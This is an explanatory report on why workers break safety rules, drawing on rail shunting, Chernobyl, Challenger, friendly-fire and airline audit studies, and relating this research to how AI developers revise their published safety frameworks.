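# Unworkable Safety Rules, Routine Violation and the Revision of AI Safety Frameworks

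## What does it mean for a safety rule to be unworkable?

Organizations that do dangerous work write procedures for it, such as airline checklists, nuclear plant operating procedures and railway rule books. Workers depart from these procedures fairly often, sometimes out of haste or bravado, and sometimes because nobody could follow them that day and still finish the job. Safety researchers have spent decades trying to tell these cases apart. Their findings are now relevant to artificial intelligence because AI companies have published safety rules for themselves and begun to rewrite them.

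### Work as imagined and work as done

Work as imagined is how designers, managers and regulators believe people do a job, or think they should do it, while work as done is how people actually do it. Deutsch (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, took these terms from the safety scientist Erik Hollnagel and applied them to hospitals. Managers base training and controls on work as imagined.

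In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), the psychologist James Reason describes a job that shows the gap well. Shunters on British Rail joined wagons into trains. An engine pushed one set of wagons slowly towards a stationary set, and the shunter hooked the two together. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between the wagons while any of them were moving, so the shunter had to wait until everything stopped before climbing down between them to attach the shackle.

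On some wagons, though, the shackle was too short to reach once the buffers, the sprung pads at the wagon ends, had pushed back out to their full length. It reached only at the moment when the wagons met and the buffers were fully compressed. To couple those wagons with the equipment at hand, a shunter had to be standing in the gap already as they came together. In British Rail's last years, before 1994, shunters died between the buffers every year. British Rail had not neglected its rule book, which it amended every six months.

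Railway staff knew how much train service depended on people not insisting on the rules, and they used this in labor disputes. Train crews "worked to rule", which included taking every break and rest period they were due, something they did not regularly do. By the end of the day, trains were scattered across the country and the timetable was in disorder.

Managers can miss the gap between imagined and actual work for a long time. Deutsch observes that hospital staff often finish a task despite a missing drug or broken equipment, without necessarily reporting the obstacle, and people also behave differently when they know an executive is watching. Ashraf and Sasangohar (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, found that few studies had compared imagined and actual work under normal conditions, particularly in oil, gas and petrochemicals. Accident investigations are detailed, but they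 start from days when something went wrong.

### Errors and violations

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, without any intent to cause harm. It differs from an error, which is unintended, and from sabotage, which is intended to cause harm and is a separate subject. The operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 committed both errors and violations. One of them, through a slip, let the reactor's power fall below the level the test plan required. The operators then deliberately shut down one safety system after another so that engineers could finish testing an electrical device. Those were violations because the operators wanted the test to succeed and intended no harm.

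A violation may be harmless by itself. In Reason's account, the danger often comes from an error that someone makes while breaking the rule. For example, the shunter steps between the wagons, as he has on many other days, but this time misjudges the distance. Reason distinguishes four types of violation.

*Routine* violations are habitual corner-cutting. Reason illustrates them with a city park where people leave the landscape architect's paths and wear muddy tracks across the grass between the bus stop and the underground station. Such violations are common where the official procedure is clumsy and nobody is punished for skipping it or rewarded for following it.

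*Optimizing* violations serve a personal goal that has little to do with the task, usually excitement. For example, a driver might speed for pleasure, or a ship's officer who is bored on a long voyage might steer closer to an oncoming vessel than the procedures allow to show off their ship-handling. Several collisions have begun this way.

*Necessary* violations, like the shunter's, are those without which the job cannot be done. According to Reason, they arise because the people who write procedures usually respond to an accident by prohibiting whatever action contributed to it. Over the years the range of permitted actions shrinks, while the range of actions the job requires may stay the same. At some point the rules no longer permit everything the job requires, and workers have to break them to get it done.

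*Exceptional* violations happen in circumstances that are new to the person, where training helps little or fails under pressure. Reason's main case is the last half hour before the Chernobyl explosion. In another case, which has happened more than once on oil pipelines, one of two inspectors jumps into a pit and collapses in hydrogen sulfide fumes. The other jumps in as well, despite having learned to stay out and radio for help.

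One type of violation can turn into another. People who first break a rule because they have no choice often find that the forbidden way is also easier, and it becomes a habit. A shunter who first stood in the gap because one shackle was too short might soon stand there for every wagon. Someone who saw only the later behavior would have trouble telling whether the rule had ever been impossible to follow.

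Asking people does not settle it either. Reason lists the reasons that petrochemical workers gave for not following formal procedures. Some said that the job would not get done if they followed the procedure to the letter. Others did not know that a procedure existed, preferred to rely on their own skill, or assumed that they already knew what it contained. Only the complaint about the job not getting done describes a rule that people could not follow. In a survey of about 4,000 people at a large plant in north-west England, 56 percent of operators used informal procedures, often called "black books", that workers had written for themselves. So did 51 percent of managers, which rather spoils the idea that management never knows how people do the work. (Reason cites a personal communication for these figures, so the survey's methods are hard to check.)

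### Unworkable rules and costly rules

A safety rule is unworkable if people cannot follow it and still do their job with the time, staff, equipment or knowledge available. If they can follow it, but only by giving up output, speed or money, the rule is burdensome rather than unworkable. The two are easy to confuse, and anyone who wants to remove a burdensome rule has a reason to call it unworkable.

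Workplace inspectors often have to judge whether a rule is unworkable or only hard to follow. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gives an example in its 2020 field manual. An inspector finds a table saw without its guard, and the employer says a guard would interfere with the work. The inspector should then find out whether the guard would make the work "impossible or merely more difficult", whether the employer could use it for some of the cuts, and whether the employer has ever tried one or looked for another way to reduce the hazard. If the guard would only slow the sawing, the employer may sincerely believe the rule is unworkable, but it is only hard to follow.

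OSHA also puts the burden of proof on the employer. The employer must show that the guard would prevent the work, and that it either took reasonable alternative steps to protect the workers or had no alternative.

Whether a rule is unworkable depends heavily on what "available" means in the definition, as the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows. On March 6, 1987, the ship left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, against shipping regulations, and capsized when water poured onto the car deck. The British government's page on the inquiry, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the number of dead as 193. According to Reason, the ship had only two officers to supervise three operations in widely separated places. Reliably making sure the doors were shut was close to unworkable for those officers, but the company could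 have paid to make it easier. The crews had already taken industrial action to get adequate staffing, and management had turned down a request for warning lights on the bridge because of the expense. The lights were later installed in the fleet's other ferries for a few hundred pounds each.

The same rule can be unworkable for the people who must carry it out but only expensive for the organization that decides how many people and what equipment they get. Whether the rule counts as unworkable therefore depends on whose constraints we treat as fixed.

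A rule can also be easy to follow and still be wrong. After the first explosion on the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in 1988, the emergency procedure required everyone to go to the galley area, near the top of the accommodation. Most of those who went there died, because the galley lay in the path of a later fireball. A group of divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived. Nobody would defend such a rule. The hard cases are rules that would protect people if somebody paid for what it takes to follow them.

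### AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if a model has them. These capabilities typically include helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the number of companies with a framework at twelve or more, over twice as many as a year earlier. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft,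 Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", but the law has begun to require them. California now requires a published framework from developers that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power and, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of a material change, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

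Many frameworks have contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the developer lacks adequate safeguards. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic removed its version, which had always had an escape clause, from its policy in February 2026.

### The claim and its three steps

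Williams and Freund (2026) commented on that change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They judged that a company does better to admit the limits it works under than to hold on to promises that "won't be followed in practice". The history of industrial safety seems to support them. British Rail's rule protected nobody when the shackle was too short, and it may have let managers believe that nobody was standing in the gap.

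The judgment can be stated as a general argument with three steps: people ignore impractical rules, silently ignoring a rule does more harm than openly changing it, and the organization should therefore revise the rule. Any one of these steps can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The fact that people ignore a rule is weak evidence that it is impractical. People also ignore practical rules, as when they walk across the grass in a park instead of taking the path, and they put up with some very irksome ones. Reason gives the example of hard hats and safety boots on a hot day, which are unpleasant to wear even for people who see that they save lives. The review *Rule breaking in organizations* (2025) collects explanations for rule breaking that range from self-interest to a wish to help others, and concludes that no single managerial response suits them all. To find out whether a rule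 is impractical, somebody has to look at the job it applies to.

Silence did harm on the *Herald*, which used negative reporting. The master heard nothing about the doors, so he wrongly assumed they were shut. Silence also gives a group time to get used to a danger, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance. But openly changing a rule has drawbacks too. A rule that people follow four days out of five still protects them on those four days, and an organization that withdraws it may lose that protection. Withdrawing the rule also removes a text that a worker, regulator or journalist could have cited against the organization.

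The shunters' case complicates the claim that the remaining remedy is to revise the rule. Their rule was unworkable, and some of them died breaking it. Revising it to let them stand between moving wagons would have matched the rule to how they worked, but the danger would have remained. Longer shackles would have made the original rule workable. Where a rule is workable but expensive, the organization can also pay to follow it, or a regulator can force it to.

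Reason doubts that policing achieves much, citing a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform. Four factors explained 64 percent of the variation in how much the operators violated rules: whether they expected to break them, what opportunities they saw for working another way, how skilled they felt, and how well the work was planned. Supervision and punishment explained 20 percent on their own, and adding them to the four factors raised the total only to 67 percent. These figures support Reason's view less strongly than they appear to. Expecting to break rules is very close to breaking them, which is what the model was meant to predict. People on a single platform also presumably worked under much the same supervision, so it could not have explained much of the difference between them, even though stricter supervision for everyone might have reduced violations.

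These findings also concern workers who had to follow rules and work within budgets that other people had set. An AI developer writes its own framework and decides how much to spend on complying with it. In the *Herald* case, it would be in the position of the two officers and also of the management that refused the lights.

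## How do written rules come to be ignored without anyone deciding to drop them?

Most rules that fall out of use are never formally dropped. Researchers have studied how this happens mainly by talking to workers and by tracing the causes of disasters. Workers mostly describe rules that they could have followed but found slow or pointless, while accident researchers describe organizations that changed so gradually that nobody noticed. Managers were largely following the rules in the accident researchers' most famous case, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

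### The reasons workers give

*The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations* (Mascini, 2005) examines a Dutch factory where about 270 people made coke, a fuel used in steelmaking, among explosive gases and heavy machinery. The managers had volunteered the factory because its accident rate stayed above average despite heavy spending on safety. Mascini spent a month with the shifts in 1995, then collected 104 questionnaires and held 69 interviews in 1998.

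The workers cared about safety. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated healthy and safe production 4.6 on average and the next most important goal, getting on with colleagues, 3.3. They followed most of the rules without hesitation, and Mascini found three kinds of reason for breaking the others.

Workers ignored some rules because following them was too much trouble. Two mechanics had already carried their hoses and extinguishers from one oven to another when they realized they still had two bolts to grind at the first. Carrying everything back would have taken half an hour, so one of them hurriedly ground the bolts without the equipment while the other kept watch.

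Other violations came from superiors. Welding near the gas-cleaning plant normally required a permit, fire extinguishers and a carbon monoxide sample. An inspector recalled that once, when production was in trouble, the crew took only the sample and started work without a permit. Workers who refused such jobs could expect ridicule. One operator refused to ride down into a tank in a container made for scaffold pipes. The shift supervisor went down in it instead, and afterwards kept reminding the operator that it had gone fine.

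The reason Mascini found most often for ignoring a rule, though without counting cases, was that workers considered it "foolish" or "impossible". They used "impossible" loosely, for any rule that seemed too general, far-fetched or counterproductive. For example, a repairman complained of spending half an hour collecting a form, extinguishers and other gear for a weld that took two or three minutes. He could have followed the rule, but he preferred to use a fire hose that was already there, which he thought protected him just as well.

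His managers would probably have disagreed, but some of them made the same judgment about their own work. A shipping supervisor always told his staff to turn off the gas pipes before a certain job but did not always do so himself, because he reckoned he had twenty minutes before the gas came back. It is impossible to tell from interviews whether he had stopped seeing a real danger or the rule was stricter than it needed to be.

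Mascini also cites cases in which the rule itself was at fault. A Dutch bar owner reported that the fire brigade wanted garbage kept outdoors while the refuse collectors wanted it kept indoors, and nobody could obey both. In another study, electricians on high-voltage lines left off some of their protective equipment because it blocked their view and slowed their reactions. They could have worn all of it, but apparently that would have made them less safe in some ways.

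*Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007) found a similar mixture among road-maintenance crews at a large British construction company. The company required hard hats on every site, but crews setting up roadworks had to run across three lanes of live motorway carrying a sign, with their hats bouncing or falling off. A construction manager called this ridiculous, and the company later granted exemptions. The rule was close to unworkable, since a worker could hardly hold both the hat and the sign and still cross quickly.

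Other rules were merely slow or expensive to follow. The company made electricians work in pairs so that one could stay on the ground and look out for his colleague and the public. Experienced electricians thought this unnecessary, and a safety adviser suspected that the one on the ground usually sat in the vehicle reading the newspaper. Crews working at height sometimes went without a harness or guard rail, explaining that they were only up there for a few minutes.

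The limits on vibrating tools are harder to classify. Long exposure causes vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition, so the law limits a worker's daily exposure. Workers estimated their exposure afterwards, in ways that let them finish the job, and managers did not check the estimates closely. One foreman was the only chainsaw operator on a tree-clearing contract that had fallen behind. Nobody told him to exceed the limit, but he did so to bring the work back on schedule. Everyone congratulated him on catching up, and he developed white finger.

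With only one trained operator, the foreman could not meet both the limit and the schedule, so the rule was unworkable for him. The company could comply, but only by paying to train more operators, which it later did after the foreman pushed for it. His position resembled that of the overstretched officers on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

Iszatt-White probably saw less rule-breaking than there was. On the more dangerous sites a supervisor or safety officer accompanied her, and the men apologized when they swore in front of her.

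### How often people depart from the text

Neither study measured how common violations were. *The realities of procedure deviance* (Mendoza, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Texas A&M University, asked people at a large chemical company for estimates. The 26 operators said they departed from procedures 30.8 percent of the time on average. The 13 administrators, who managed or reviewed procedures, put it at 19.8 percent. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent and only 39 people took part, so the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance.

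Three of the administrators had based their estimates on internal error reports, and those estimates averaged 5 percent. Three people are a very small sample, but a low figure is to be expected from error reports, because a shortcut that works does not usually produce one.

Twelve of the operators said they departed from the text more on tasks they did often, because they knew those tasks well enough to find a better way. One of them, when loading a rail car, finished everything at ground level before climbing up, whatever order the procedure gave. Five gave organizational reasons, including mistakes in the procedures that forced them to do something else. Seven mentioned the influence of trainers and workmates, which none of the administrators did. Most of these explanations concern procedures that the operators could have followed.

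In *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026) used hard-hat cameras, rather than memory, to record how 14 experienced operators loaded chemicals into rail cars and trucks. Three coders compared 1,422 steps with the written procedures and found that the operators departed from the procedures in 32.9 percent of them. The operators changed the order in about 15 percent of steps, used a different method in about 10 percent, and left something out or added something, such as an extra safety check, in about 8 percent.

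Ashraf and colleagues take the operators' success on every task as a sign that the departures were "positive adaptations". Some surely were, but that success is weak evidence for it.

### Why a clean record proves little

The cameras recorded 40 procedures. If the operators' way of working carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each time, which would be far too high for a routine job, there would still be a 96 percent chance that all 40 ended safely.

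If each use of a shortcut independently leads to disaster with probability *p*, the chance of *n* safe uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares two shortcuts, one ten times as dangerous as the other.

| Number of uses | Chance of no disaster at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of no disaster at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% |

A worker who has used a shortcut 100 times without trouble has a lot of experience with it but little evidence that it is the safer one, because 100 safe uses are nearly as likely with the dangerous shortcut. If the worker started out thinking the two equally probable, those uses should raise the probability of the safer one only from 50 to 52 percent. It would take about 3,300 safe uses to make the odds 20 to 1, and over that many uses the dangerous shortcut would cause three disasters on average.

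Pooling the experience of many workers would help show how dangerous the shortcut is. If 1,000 people each used it 100 times, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per use would produce about 100 disasters, while a risk of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 10. Counting close calls would reveal the difference sooner and with less harm. But someone has to know that people are using the shortcut, and how often, so workers who hide a violation make it much harder to find out how dangerous it is.

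### Rasmussen's migration toward the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) built a general model of how shortcuts accumulate. He pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes out of business beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

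Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary. People also keep trying small variations, because conditions change from day to day and no procedure settles every detail. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. People tend to keep the variations that save money or effort, so the whole pattern of work migrates toward the boundary. Crossing it may cause an accident if the crossing is irreversible.

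According to Rasmussen, people fail to notice and stop because hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so breaching one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a fault occurs in one job in 100, and two independent checks each miss one fault in ten. A fault gets past both checks in one job in 10,000. If the crew drops one check, a fault gets through in one job in 1,000. These are the two risks in the table. After dropping the check, the crew would probably see no difference for hundreds of jobs.

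How close one person is to an accident also depends on which protections other people have already weakened. Rasmussen's diagram of the *Herald* disaster includes extra equipment that made the ship less stable, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, time pressure, and a transfer to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure. People in separate departments and companies made these decisions, and none of them could see the combined effect.

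In this model, people can gradually stop following a workable rule simply because following it takes time, effort or money. Departing from a rule does not necessarily bring the work closer to an accident, because the limit in the rule book may not match the real safety boundary. Rasmussen thought that people practically never follow instructions exactly, because the writers usually consider one task in isolation while workers handle several at once. He wanted organizations to show people where the real boundary was and let them practice coping near it. He expected pressure to use up any extra safety margin, and safety campaigns to work only while someone kept them going.

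The evidence for migration is thinner than its influence suggests. Rasmussen relied on court reports about Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, all of them disasters. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, but its builders gave it the pressures that Rasmussen described. The simulation shows that the account is coherent, but it cannot show that real organizations behave this way or how fast they drift.

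### Snook's practical drift

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. The weather was clear, but the fighter pilots looked at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones. An AWACS, a radar plane that directs other aircraft, was on duty to warn American aircraft of threats.

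In his book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, attributed the accident to what he called practical drift. The publisher, Princeton University Press, gives his definition as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

Planners write rules for the whole operation, assuming that its units will depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly affect each other, and each adjusts the rules that suit its own work badly. The adjustments work, newcomers learn them as the normal way of doing things, and after a while nobody thinks of them as departures from the rules. When the units do eventually depend on one another, each follows its own habits while assuming that the others are following the written rules.

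In Iraq, the helicopters had stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the no-fly zone, as they commonly did, while the fighters used the frequency for flights inside it, so neither could hear the other. The AWACS crew could have relayed information between them. But the day's flight orders contained no details about the helicopters, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, and the AWACS controller did not pass on the information. The fighter pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area they were about to search.

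Practical drift can happen under much less pressure than Rasmussen's migration. The helicopter crews' habit may have been sensible for them, but it became dangerous because others still relied on the written rule. This is perhaps the best argument for openly changing a rule that people have stopped following. If the rule book had described what the helicopter crews did, the fighter crews and controllers could have planned for it.

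Snook built the theory from a single accident, though, and other theories fit that accident too. Leveson, Allen and Storey used the same accident to try out a model in which accidents result from inadequate control at each level of an organization, from the people doing the work to those who supervise and regulate them.

### Vaughan and the *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup, and the designers expected that the gas would never damage either. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, the gas eroded a primary ring.

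The engineers investigated the damage, ran tests, and concluded that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal, and that the backup would hold if the first seal failed. NASA accepted the risk and flew again. When the damage recurred, the engineers could compare it with earlier damage that had turned out to be harmless. The original expectation of no damage gradually stopped being the standard.

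By the end of 1982, NASA had concluded from tests that the backup ring might fail to seal, because the joint opened slightly under pressure. It therefore put the joint in Criticality 1, the category for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for parts this important. In 1983 managers waived the requirement for the booster joints, and the flights continued.

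In April 1985, gas burned through a primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint and eroded the backup ring as well. NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal hold on flights until engineers solve a problem or a manager records a reason for flying anyway. The manager of the booster project waived the constraint for one flight after another. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion of primary rings on 14 of the 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last, including nine of the last ten. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, nevertheless suggested that NASA treat the problem as closed.

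On the evening of January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about −1°C. In a teleconference with NASA managers, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 12°C, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. The flight at 12°C had the worst leakage past a primary ring in these joints. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 24°C, and the engineers had too little test data from colder conditions to show a clear trend.

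The NASA managers attacked the reasoning. One said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to confer in private and was away for about half an hour. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without the engineers who had objected, to recommend a launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died.

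In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan found that managers had largely conformed to NASA's rules and culture, rather than breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. Mascini explains that she tried to forget the outcome by working mainly from documents written before the accident, which let her see the decisions as the participants had. The managers had classified the part that later failed, reviewed its condition before flights and issued waivers as the procedures allowed. On the evening before the launch, they demanded quantitative evidence, as they normally did, and the engineers did not have it.

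Conforming to the rules did not make the decision a good one. The shortage of data from cold conditions was itself a reason to wait, but the managers treated it as a weakness in the case for waiting. Still, if Vaughan is right, *Challenger* is not a case of people ignoring an unworkable rule. NASA could have obeyed the launch constraint by keeping the shuttles on the ground until it had repaired the joint, although that would have been expensive and embarrassing. Nor did NASA ignore the constraint silently, since the managers put their waivers on record. However, the senior officials who gave the final approval did not know about the constraint or about the engineers' objection the night before.

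Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" has since taken on a wider meaning. The deviance at NASA was chiefly in the O-rings, which did not perform as their designers had predicted. Later writers often apply the term to workers who break rules, and even Iszatt-White describes Vaughan's subject as routine rule violations that become accepted practice. The two processes may well have something in common, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

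Past success can give false reassurance. One of the space shuttle's booster managers said that the risk of O-ring erosion was "accepted and indeed expected", so nobody had to resolve it before the next flight. Twenty-four missions had come home safely, but a shuttle with a 1-in-100 chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 flights safely about 79 percent of the time. The eroded rings, which NASA had recovered after most of its recent flights, were far better evidence than the safe landings because they showed that the joint was not working as designed.

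### What later research has found

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases for work on normalization of deviance in dangerous industries and analyzed 33 studies, 14 of them on healthcare. They grouped what these studies described into seven components: loss of the sense of danger, pressure to produce, badly designed procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and the quality of an organization's response to early warnings. They also diagrammed a cycle in which people depart from a rule, suffer no harm, come to see less risk, and depart further.

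In some of the examples, the workplace made the rules hard to follow. Hospital staff cleaned their hands less often when washing stations were inconveniently placed, and when barcode scanners were broken, they skipped the scan so that patients would get their medication on time. On some railway journeys, drivers passed one caution signal after another, and the signals lost much of their meaning.

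In another example, clinicians disconnected a patient's monitors before the patient had fully woken from anesthesia, to free the operating room sooner. New protective equipment could also encourage shortcuts, because people took it as permission to relax the older precautions.

Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three discussed the loss of a sense of danger, compared with eight of nine papers on process industries such as oil and chemicals. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that medicine's emphasis on individual blame may keep such problems out of sight. The difference could equally come from what researchers chose to write about.

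That doubt applies to the whole review. Sedlar and colleagues classify 13 of the 33 items as conceptual articles, which contain arguments about the idea but no new observations. Many of the others reanalyze accident reports or legal claims. Sedlar and colleagues did not use a formal tool to grade the studies' quality, one person did all the coding, and they describe their model as preliminary and untested. The number of papers that mention production pressure shows how popular that explanation is, but not how often production pressure causes violations or whether relieving it would reduce them.

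Researchers who start from an explosion or a crash can nearly always find ignored warnings and broken rules in the years before it. To know whether these caused the accident, they would have to compare the organization with similar ones that had no accident, and they rarely do. Mascini points out that researchers who study unusually safe organizations make the reverse mistake when they credit good management for a clean record that may be partly due to luck.

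The operators filmed in Texas A&M's study departed from the written procedure in about a third of their steps, and nothing went wrong. If one of the rail cars had exploded, investigators would have found many departures from procedure in the hours before, but they would have found them just as easily on any other day.

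## How often do airline pilots depart from procedures?

Airlines can measure how often crews depart from procedures on routine scheduled flights through a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which a trained observer sits in the spare cockpit seat and records what the crew does. In the largest collection of these observations, crews appeared to break at least one procedure on purpose on about half of the flights.

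### How an audit works

The method began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots were using its new training in cockpit teamwork on real flights. Researchers from the University of Texas helped the airline observe more than 450 flights. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), who developed the method, recall in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* that their biggest concern was whether pilots would behave normally in front of an observer.

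Many of an audit's rules exist to win the pilots' trust. Management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations to discipline a pilot, and every pilot receives a copy. The observer does not record names, dates or flight numbers. If a crew refuses to be observed, the observer takes another flight. If many crews refuse, the airline should suspend the audit. By 2003, after more than 2,200 flights, the developers knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot because of an observation.

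Most observers are pilots from the same airline. Management and the union each draw up a list of candidates, and only people on both lists can take part. They train for five days and then observe at most about 15 flights each, because writing up one flight can take three or four hours. Afterwards, a few people from different parts of the airline check the records with an analyst. They might find that an observer marked a pilot down for omitting a callout that no written procedure required.

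Eames-Brown (2007), in *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit*, describes a small audit at Regional Express, an Australian airline. Six observers watched 30 crews on 57 flights in April and May 2005. Four were the airline's own pilots, who made 51 of the observations. The other two came from the LOSA Collaborative, which the method's developers set up to run audits.

The observers sort what they see into threats, errors and undesired aircraft states. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, defines a threat as something outside the crew's control that makes the flight harder, such as a thunderstorm or a mistaken instruction from air traffic control. Regional Express crews met an average of 4.9 threats per flight. An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from what the crew or the airline intended.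 In an undesired aircraft state, the crew has put the aircraft at unnecessary risk, for instance by flying at the wrong altitude. The observers also record whether anyone caught each error and what it led to.

The audits also count violations as errors, calling them "intentional noncompliance", although Reason defines errors as unintended. The manual's four other error categories are flawed execution of a procedure, miscommunication, lack of skill or knowledge, and risky decisions on matters that no procedure covers.

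Continental Airlines held an audit in 1996, trained all its pilots in managing errors, and repeated the audit in 2000. The second audit recorded 70 percent fewer approaches outside the airline's limits. Continental made other changes in those years, so the training may not account for the whole drop.

### What other records miss

Accident investigators study flights that ended badly. Airlines have several sources of information about other flights, but ICAO explains why each gives a poor picture of normal work. Incident reports, like the chemical company's error reports, seldom include the shortcuts that everyone uses. Pilots in a simulator have no schedule to keep, so they follow procedures. Flight recorders show the aircraft's speed and altitude, but not whether anyone read the checklist.

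The number of voluntary reports can also change for unknown reasons. Air Mobility Command, which flies the US Air Force's transport and tanker aircraft, received 688 safety reports from aircrews in fiscal year 2024 and 483 in the first eleven months of fiscal year 2025. The command's safety magazine, The Mobility Forum (2026), suggested that crews might be flying less, might see little value in the program or might already have too much paperwork, but said that the cause was unknown. A fall in reports could mean that crews made fewer mistakes or that they reported fewer of them.

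Audits by a jump-seat observer do not depend on the crew's memory or willingness to write a report, but they probably undercount violations because the crew knows it is being watched. They still record many, and some crews discuss plans to break a procedure while the observer is listening.

### The rates

James Klinect, who ran the LOSA Collaborative, presented its results at an aviation safety conference in 2013. The organization had by then collected more than 20,000 observations at more than 70 airlines, and its observers had recorded at least one case of intentional noncompliance on 49 percent of the flights (Werfelman, 2013, *Intentionally Noncompliant*).

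The most common departures from procedure were leaving out altitude callouts and running checklists from memory. Crews also continued landings that the rules required them to abandon and started their taxi duties while still on the runway. Pilots flying by hand changed the flight guidance settings themselves, which many airlines assign to the other pilot.

Air Mobility Command pilots departed from procedures on 40 percent of 700 flights between 2019 and 2023, according to Cord and Powell's *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*. Most of the violations concerned checklists or the division of work between the pilot who flies and the pilot who monitors. On 10 percent of the flights, the crew failed to catch or correct at least one violation, but this rarely put the aircraft in an undesired state.

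The difference between 49 and 40 percent does not show that crews have become more compliant. Military transport crews have different procedures from airline crews, and the airlines in Klinect's collection had chosen to be audited.

The command's figures appear to be the most recent published. Airlines still use the method. *LAST Training Prepares Pilots to Lead Safety Committees and Support Safety Programs* (2026), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, lists it among the main sources of safety data. But the audits are voluntary, and under the guidance in the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), American airlines do not have to share the results even with their regulator.

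### A closer count

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study, covered fewer flights in much more detail. Berman, an airline pilot and experienced LOSA observer, rode on 60 flights at three airlines. He tried to write down every departure from procedure, including trivial ones and ones the crew could hardly have avoided.

He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38. An earlier analysis of 314 audited flights, by Klinect and two colleagues, found an average of 1.84 errors per flight, 54 percent of them intentional. The number of deviations a study finds evidently depends heavily on how closely the observer looks.

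| Type of deviation | Number | Share caught | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% | Skipping the first of two checks (48) |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% | Making a callout late or not at all (211) |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% | Setting equipment wrongly (62) |
| All | 899 | 18% | |

Many airline checklists are meant to be a second check. The pilot first sets the switches in a fixed order from memory and then reads the checklist to confirm the most important ones. In 48 cases, the pilot skipped the first step and set the switches while reading. That saves time, but it removes the second check, and the pilot may never look at items not on the list. In another 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without properly looking at it, or said it was set correctly when it was not. Pilots ran the checklist from memory 17 times.

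Most of the late or missing callouts were the one a pilot has to make when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. A chime sounds at about that point, and pilots often waited for it. The callout is supposed to be independent of the chime, which may not sound if somebody has entered the wrong altitude.

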